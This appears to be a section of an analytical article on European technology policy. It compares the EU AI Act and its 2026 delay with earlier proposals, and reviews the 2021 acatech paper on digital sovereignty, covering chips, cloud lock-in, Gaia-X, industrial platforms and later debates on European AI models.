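The AI Act also imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. The European Commission had proposed a risk-based approach in February 2020, before either certification paper appeared, so the idea did not originate with PLS. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission's 2021 proposal distinguished between unacceptable, high and limited risk. Parliament and the member states then added a chapter that regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, which partly fills the gap in the white paper's approach.

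The Act applies in part, but the duties for high-risk systems, including the rules closest to the PLS proposal, have yet to take effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. For stand-alone systems, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists education and credit assessment among the uses affected, and the white paper has an example from each field. For AI built into products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. These products include medical devices, so the delay may affect diagnostic systems like the one in Streibich's example.

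Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

The Act is less strict than the white paper about who checks AI systems. As adopted in 2024, it lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products, including systems for university admissions and credit scoring. Heesen and colleagues wanted an independent body to check the allocation of university places and a state body to check credit scoring by powerful companies. Beining's concern about self-declaration therefore also applies to the Act, and the Act's effectiveness will depend heavily on how well national authorities monitor the market.

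Companies will also need harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write to show how a law applies in practice. Following them is usually the easiest way to show that a product complies. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards for AI more transparent, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Beining had warned six years earlier that outsiders found it hard to take part in such work.

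The dispute over overregulation also continues. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time. The delay postpones the costs for companies without removing them, but it also postpones the protection that was supposed to justify public trust. Until December 2027, companies can sell AI for university admissions or credit scoring in the EU without meeting the Act's high-risk duties.

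## The 2021 paper on European digital sovereignty

On 12 April 2021, acatech published *Digital Sovereignty*, Streibich's most detailed work on technology policy, which he wrote with Henning Kagermann and Katrin Suder. The paper examines where Europe depends on foreign technology and which of these dependencies it could reduce. Kagermann was Streibich's predecessor at acatech. Suder, a former state secretary at the defence ministry, chaired the Digital Council, which advised the federal government.

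The authors interviewed 32 people, mostly from companies. Three each came from Bosch, SAP and Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned maker of identity documents, and five came from research institutes. The American firms Qualcomm and Cloudflare took part, but none of the large American cloud providers did. The authors noted that individual interviewees might disagree with them on some points.

### Freedom to choose

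The authors defined digital sovereignty as the ability of people, companies and governments to decide freely how to shape the digital transformation and what to put first. They named three levers:

- **Technology and data.** These must be available in Europe or through guaranteed access, even in a crisis.
- **Skills.** Companies and public bodies need enough people who can assess, test and use digital technology.
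- **A single market.** European firms must be able to grow across borders, with government help to offset disadvantages such as scarce venture capital.

The paper deals mainly with technology and data. The third lever resembles the argument for a larger home market that Streibich made in his bdvb interview.

The 2021 paper rejected self-sufficiency as impossible for raw materials and wasteful for chips. It also rejected protectionism, because customers are freer when they have more suppliers. It argued that the very large American and Chinese cloud providers should stay in the European market if they met its rules on security and data protection. Where Europe had no real choice of supplier, the paper recommended investing in the next generation of a technology instead of copying the current one, and using open standards so that customers could switch. acatech also rejected self-sufficiency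 in its annual report for 2021.

They opposed protectionism but wanted to shield European chipmakers from foreign takeovers, use public purchasing strategically and strengthen the network suppliers Nokia and Ericsson against American and Asian rivals. These measures are milder than tariffs or bans, but they still favour European companies.

### Eight layers and the spread of lock-in

The authors sorted digital technology into eight layers, each building on those below:

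| Layer | Contents | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Raw materials and intermediate products | Rare earths, process chemicals | Monitor supply, find second sources, recycle |
| 1 Components | Chips, sensors, actuators | Expand production of specialised chips |
| 2 Communications | Broadband, mobile networks, satellite navigation | Open interfaces between parts of the mobile network |
| 3 Cloud infrastructure | Rented computing power and storage | Make it easy to change provider |
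| 4 Cloud platforms | Tools for building and running applications | Set up a shared industrial platform |
| 5 European data spaces | Data on mobility, health and public services | Build a mobility data space |
| 6 Software | Operating systems, office and business software, AI | Use open-source software in selected areas |
| 7 European law and values | Cybersecurity, digital identity, standards | Develop encryption, cyber defence and a European digital identity |

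The model helps explain lock-in, the dependence that arises when switching suppliers costs too much. Companies that ran their own data centres could buy standard hardware from many makers, so it hardly mattered that few of the makers were German. Cloud providers changed this by tying the hardware to their own platforms.

A machine builder, for example, might rent storage from a hyperscaler (layer 3). Its programmers might then use the same provider's database and machine learning tools (layer 4), and its production data would accumulate there (layer 5). To leave, the company would have to move the data and rewrite much of its software (layer 6). The authors argued that hyperscalers build up huge data collections this way, and that these collections give them an advantage in AI.

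AI appears in several layers because it needs suitable chips, computing power, data and software. The authors believed that Europe had to control this whole chain to create new value in industry. For computing power, they proposed that European companies link their high-performance computers, which would require some relief from competition law. They expected this to give the companies "unlimited computing resources", which is an exaggeration, since pooling lets companies share processors but does not add any. On software, they warned that even open-source tools can create dependence. Their example was TensorFlow, a free Google library that ties AI developers more closely to the company.

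### Chips and the Dresden plant

The paper advised against trying to produce the most advanced chips. Chipmakers name their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number usually means more transistors in the same space. In 2021 only TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea could make chips at five nanometres. Europe had some leverage over both, because they relied on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print circuits, and ASML relied on the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf.

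Cars, factory equipment and mobile base stations often need cheap, durable chips that use little power. The authors considered processes of 12 to 28 nanometres "good enough" for these uses, but European-owned companies also lacked capacity for these processes. GlobalFoundries made chips down to 20 nanometres in Dresden, but it belonged to Abu Dhabi and, according to the authors, had not met European industry's demand.

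They recommended that governments look into setting up a European-owned plant for chips of 20 to 60 nanometres, publicly funded at first. They did not explain why this range differed from the "good enough" one. Strength in specialised chips would also give Europe leverage if another country cut off its supply of advanced chips.

The plant that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden will meet much of this need. According to the European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024), it will make chips for cars and industry using 28/22 and 16/12 nanometre processes. The Commission expected the plant to reach its full capacity of 480,000 silicon wafers a year by 2029. GTAI (2026), Germany's trade and investment agency, expects production to start in 2027. Construction was on schedule and within budget when the builders held a topping-out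 ceremony in September 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track* (2026).

Fortune's *TSMC breaks ground on 10 billion factory in Germany* (2024) reports that TSMC holds 70% of the plant, while Bosch, Infineon and NXP hold 10% each. If Abu Dhabi's ownership of GlobalFoundries was a weakness, TSMC's majority is one too. But the paper's definition also allows for guaranteed access, and the Dresden plant provides much of that. Any company can order chips there, and the operator has promised to comply with priority orders for essential products in a crisis. The plant therefore achieves much of the paper's goal without following its proposal. The paper's interviewees included people from all three European shareholders, so it may partly reflect plans or wishes that these companies already had.

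Infineon, which is European-owned, has built a €5 billion plant of its own in Dresden for power chips, including chips for AI data centres. Stan (2026), in *Infineon opens €5 billion Dresden fab, EU Chips Act's first win*, reported that it opened on 2 July 2026 and contrasted it with Intel's cancelled plant in Magdeburg. Intel had planned to make much more advanced chips there. The cancellation fits the 2021 paper's advice, although Intel's financial troubles were a large part of the reason.

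The authors also saw a threat in Nvidia's planned purchase of Arm, a British chip designer owned by Japan's SoftBank. They wanted regulators to approve the deal only if European companies kept access to Arm's designs and expertise. In February 2022 Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal because of "significant regulatory challenges" (SoftBank Group, 2022). This removed the threat more completely than the proposed conditions would have, but the paper can hardly have been decisive, because regulators in several countries had objected.

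### Gaia-X and the Mobility Data Space

For the cloud, the authors relied on portability, the ability to move programs and data between providers. One method is to put a program in a "container" with everything it needs to run, so that it works on different clouds. Gardener, an open-source system backed by SAP and Deutsche Telekom, manages such containers. The authors hoped that basic cloud services would become interchangeable again. Containers solve only part of the problem, because a program that uses a hyperscaler's own AI service still depends on that service after it moves.

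Gaia-X, a European project for common cloud and data standards, was meant to extend this approach. European and foreign providers would follow the same binding rules, so that their services worked together and customers could switch between them.

The authors did not expect even a successful Gaia-X to replace the hyperscalers soon. They also worried about the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American providers even if it is stored in Europe. They therefore recommended working with the hyperscalers under European law while building up European services.

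The paper's main example of a data space was a planned exchange for mobility data. Carmakers, railways, local authorities and the weather service would keep their own data and share it through software "connectors". Each could set conditions on how its data was used. A travel app could then combine train times, roadworks and weather forecasts without one company storing everything. The paper acknowledged that years of attempts to persuade companies to share data had not produced the desired results.

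The Mobility Data Space opened in October 2021, before the paper's year-end deadline, and Streibich later chaired its supervisory board. Of the paper's proposals, it was carried out most directly and involved him the most. Its opening shows that partners could agree on rules, but a data space is useful only if companies keep supplying data that others want.

Gaia-X has fallen well short of its original aims. It first gave up the idea of a large federated cloud to focus on a common framework for exchanging data. In November 2026, it also gave less priority to connecting data spaces with one another, according to El Español's *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* (2026). Under a new chief executive, it plans to spend 2027 putting its existing technology into regular use and applying it to AI agents.

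Part of the difficulty is that European recovery funds are running out. Ulrich Ahle, then chief executive, had argued a month earlier in El Español's *Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X)* (2026) that data spaces must be able to survive without public money. The project still has supporters. Its November summit in Vienna drew 400 participants from more than 30 countries, and Austrian teams demonstrated data exchange in tourism, health and public administration, according to Leadersnet's *Gaia-X-Gipfel lockte 400 Teilnehmer aus über 30 Ländern nach Wien* (2026). But the authors supported Gaia-X mainly as a way to reduce the hyperscalers' dominance of cloud infrastructure, and separate exchanges like these do little to achieve that.

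### The industrial platform and Software AG

No platform dominated industry yet in 2021, and the paper argued that Europe should use this opening. Taking up an idea from industry working groups, it proposed a shared platform on which machines from any manufacturer could exchange data. The platform's two main uses would be connecting all the machines in a factory and letting manufacturers sell the use of a machine as a service. AI would analyse the data in real time, close to the machines.

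Existing products would remain separate and compete for customers, while their makers would jointly develop the connecting interfaces as open-source software. The paper's examples of products to build on were Siemens MindSphere, SAP Digital Manufacturing Cloud, Bosch IoT Suite and "ADAMOS/Software AG". Software AG, under Streibich, had founded ADAMOS as a joint venture with machine makers.

The proposal raises a question about the authors' independence. Streibich had run Software AG, a founder of ADAMOS, for 15 years, and his successor there, Sanjay Brahmawar, was one of the interviewees. Until 2020 Streibich had also chaired the supervisory board of Dürr, another ADAMOS founder. Kagermann had led SAP, whose products the paper recommended in two layers. The paper names its authors but does not mention these connections. It is therefore advice from people close to the suppliers that would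 benefit, and is not enough on its own to judge whether ADAMOS or Gardener was the best choice.

These connections do not show that Streibich sought an advantage for Software AG or that Brahmawar asked for the mention. ADAMOS was one of four examples, and the other three were competitors. Open interfaces would also have made it easier for customers to leave any of the four, including Software AG. The argument about lock-in does not depend on who made it, and the paper also criticised European suppliers because companies find it hard to replace their business software.

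Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, took control of Software AG in 2023. In July 2024, IBM completed its purchase of two of the company's main product lines, webMethods and StreamSets, for about €2.1 billion. webMethods had been Streibich's best-known acquisition, but he had left the company five years before Silver Lake took over.

The sale exposes a weakness in any plan that relies on European suppliers, because their owners can sell them. The paper had called for protection against takeovers in the chip industry but not in software. The sale also strengthens the paper's case for open interfaces, because a factory that can easily replace its software is less vulnerable when the supplier changes owners.

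The shared platform has not yet spread across industry as the authors hoped. The German initiative Manufacturing-X now pursues a similar goal by linking data along supply chains. *Europas Industrial Stack* (2026), a discussion paper from the Berlin think tank Das Progressive Zentrum, says legal uncertainty, missing standards and companies' reluctance to invest are slowing the initiative down. The 2021 paper had named similar obstacles to data sharing.

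### Does the bet on industrial AI still hold?

Like acatech, the authors expected Europe to do best in industrial AI. They did not discuss general-purpose language models, in which American and Chinese developers now lead.

The paper called for Europe to control the whole chain for industrial AI, including the chips, but advised against competing in the most advanced chip production. These positions are compatible if industrial AI consists of small systems that run beside a machine on less advanced chips, but they conflict if industry relies on large models, because training those takes large numbers of advanced processors.

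Experience so far supports part of the bet. Das Progressive Zentrum notes that Siemens's factory in Amberg analyses about 50 million data points a day, and eco found that many German companies adapt existing models to their own needs. But a company that relies on foreign models is not sovereign in the paper's sense, because even if it can choose among several, it has no guaranteed access to them in a crisis.

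Models that companies can download and run on their own servers reduce this risk, since the developer cannot switch them off. Some risk remains because European users would still depend on foreign developers for better versions.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Das Progressive Zentrum argues for the industrial route in much the same way as the 2021 paper. The think tank considers building every layer of technology too expensive for Europe and recommends "selective sovereignty", concentrating on fields where Europe is already strong. German firms, for example, hold more than 40% of the world market for industrial laser sources. It goes further than Streibich and his co-authors in wanting Europe to use lock-in to make others depend on European products. It also accepts temporary trade protection in selected fields.

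The European Commission has moved in the same direction. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, reported that it now favours industrial applications over developing highly capable European models. Its plans for sovereign clouds also do not exclude American companies. The 2021 paper would have allowed their involvement under European rules, but critics can fairly object that this leaves the existing dependence in place.

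Supporters of a broader approach want Europe to have its own infrastructure and models. In *Digitale Souveränität erreichen*, Hullin (2025) makes the case for EuroStack, an initiative led by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. According to Hullin, Europe depends on foreign suppliers for more than 80% of critical digital technologies. He calls for investment in European data centres and AI models, a sovereignty fund and a "Buy European Act" that would favour European products in critical areas. The act would guarantee demand for European suppliers, but it would also restrict the choice that comes first in the 2021 paper.

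In July 2026, Fritzi Köhler-Geib of the Bundesbank's executive board, Claudia Plattner, head of the Federal Office for Information Security, and Kristina Sinemus, Hesse's digital minister, published a proposal that combines the two routes. Their proposal, *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa*, defines sovereignty partly as the ability to develop key technologies oneself, which is more demanding than being able to choose between suppliers. The German and French governments have also published a joint definition, intended to reduce dependence and support European products, according to BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026).

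Köhler-Geib and colleagues want an "AI Airbus" to build a second European frontier model. Two to four countries would each contribute capital and an experienced company to this new firm, and the EU would pay it to develop the model. They also want models for individual industries, which companies could use for free in return for supplying training data.

The 2021 paper rates the frontier model's effect on sovereignty at five out of five and that of the industry models at four. But it predicts that the industry models will be ready sooner and rates every step towards them as fairly easy, while several steps towards the frontier model score three or less for feasibility. The comparison with Airbus suggests that such a project could take decades. The consortium began in 1970 and, according to the paper, was firmly established only by the 1990s. AI developers release new models every few months,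 so a European model could be outdated before it was ready.

The 2021 paper advised against copying existing technology, which is a reason not to build another model of the current kind. That advice fits better with a smaller proposal in the July paper, to fund research that might lead directly to the next stage of AI. Köhler-Geib and colleagues rate the proposal's effect at either one or five, depending on whether the research succeeds.
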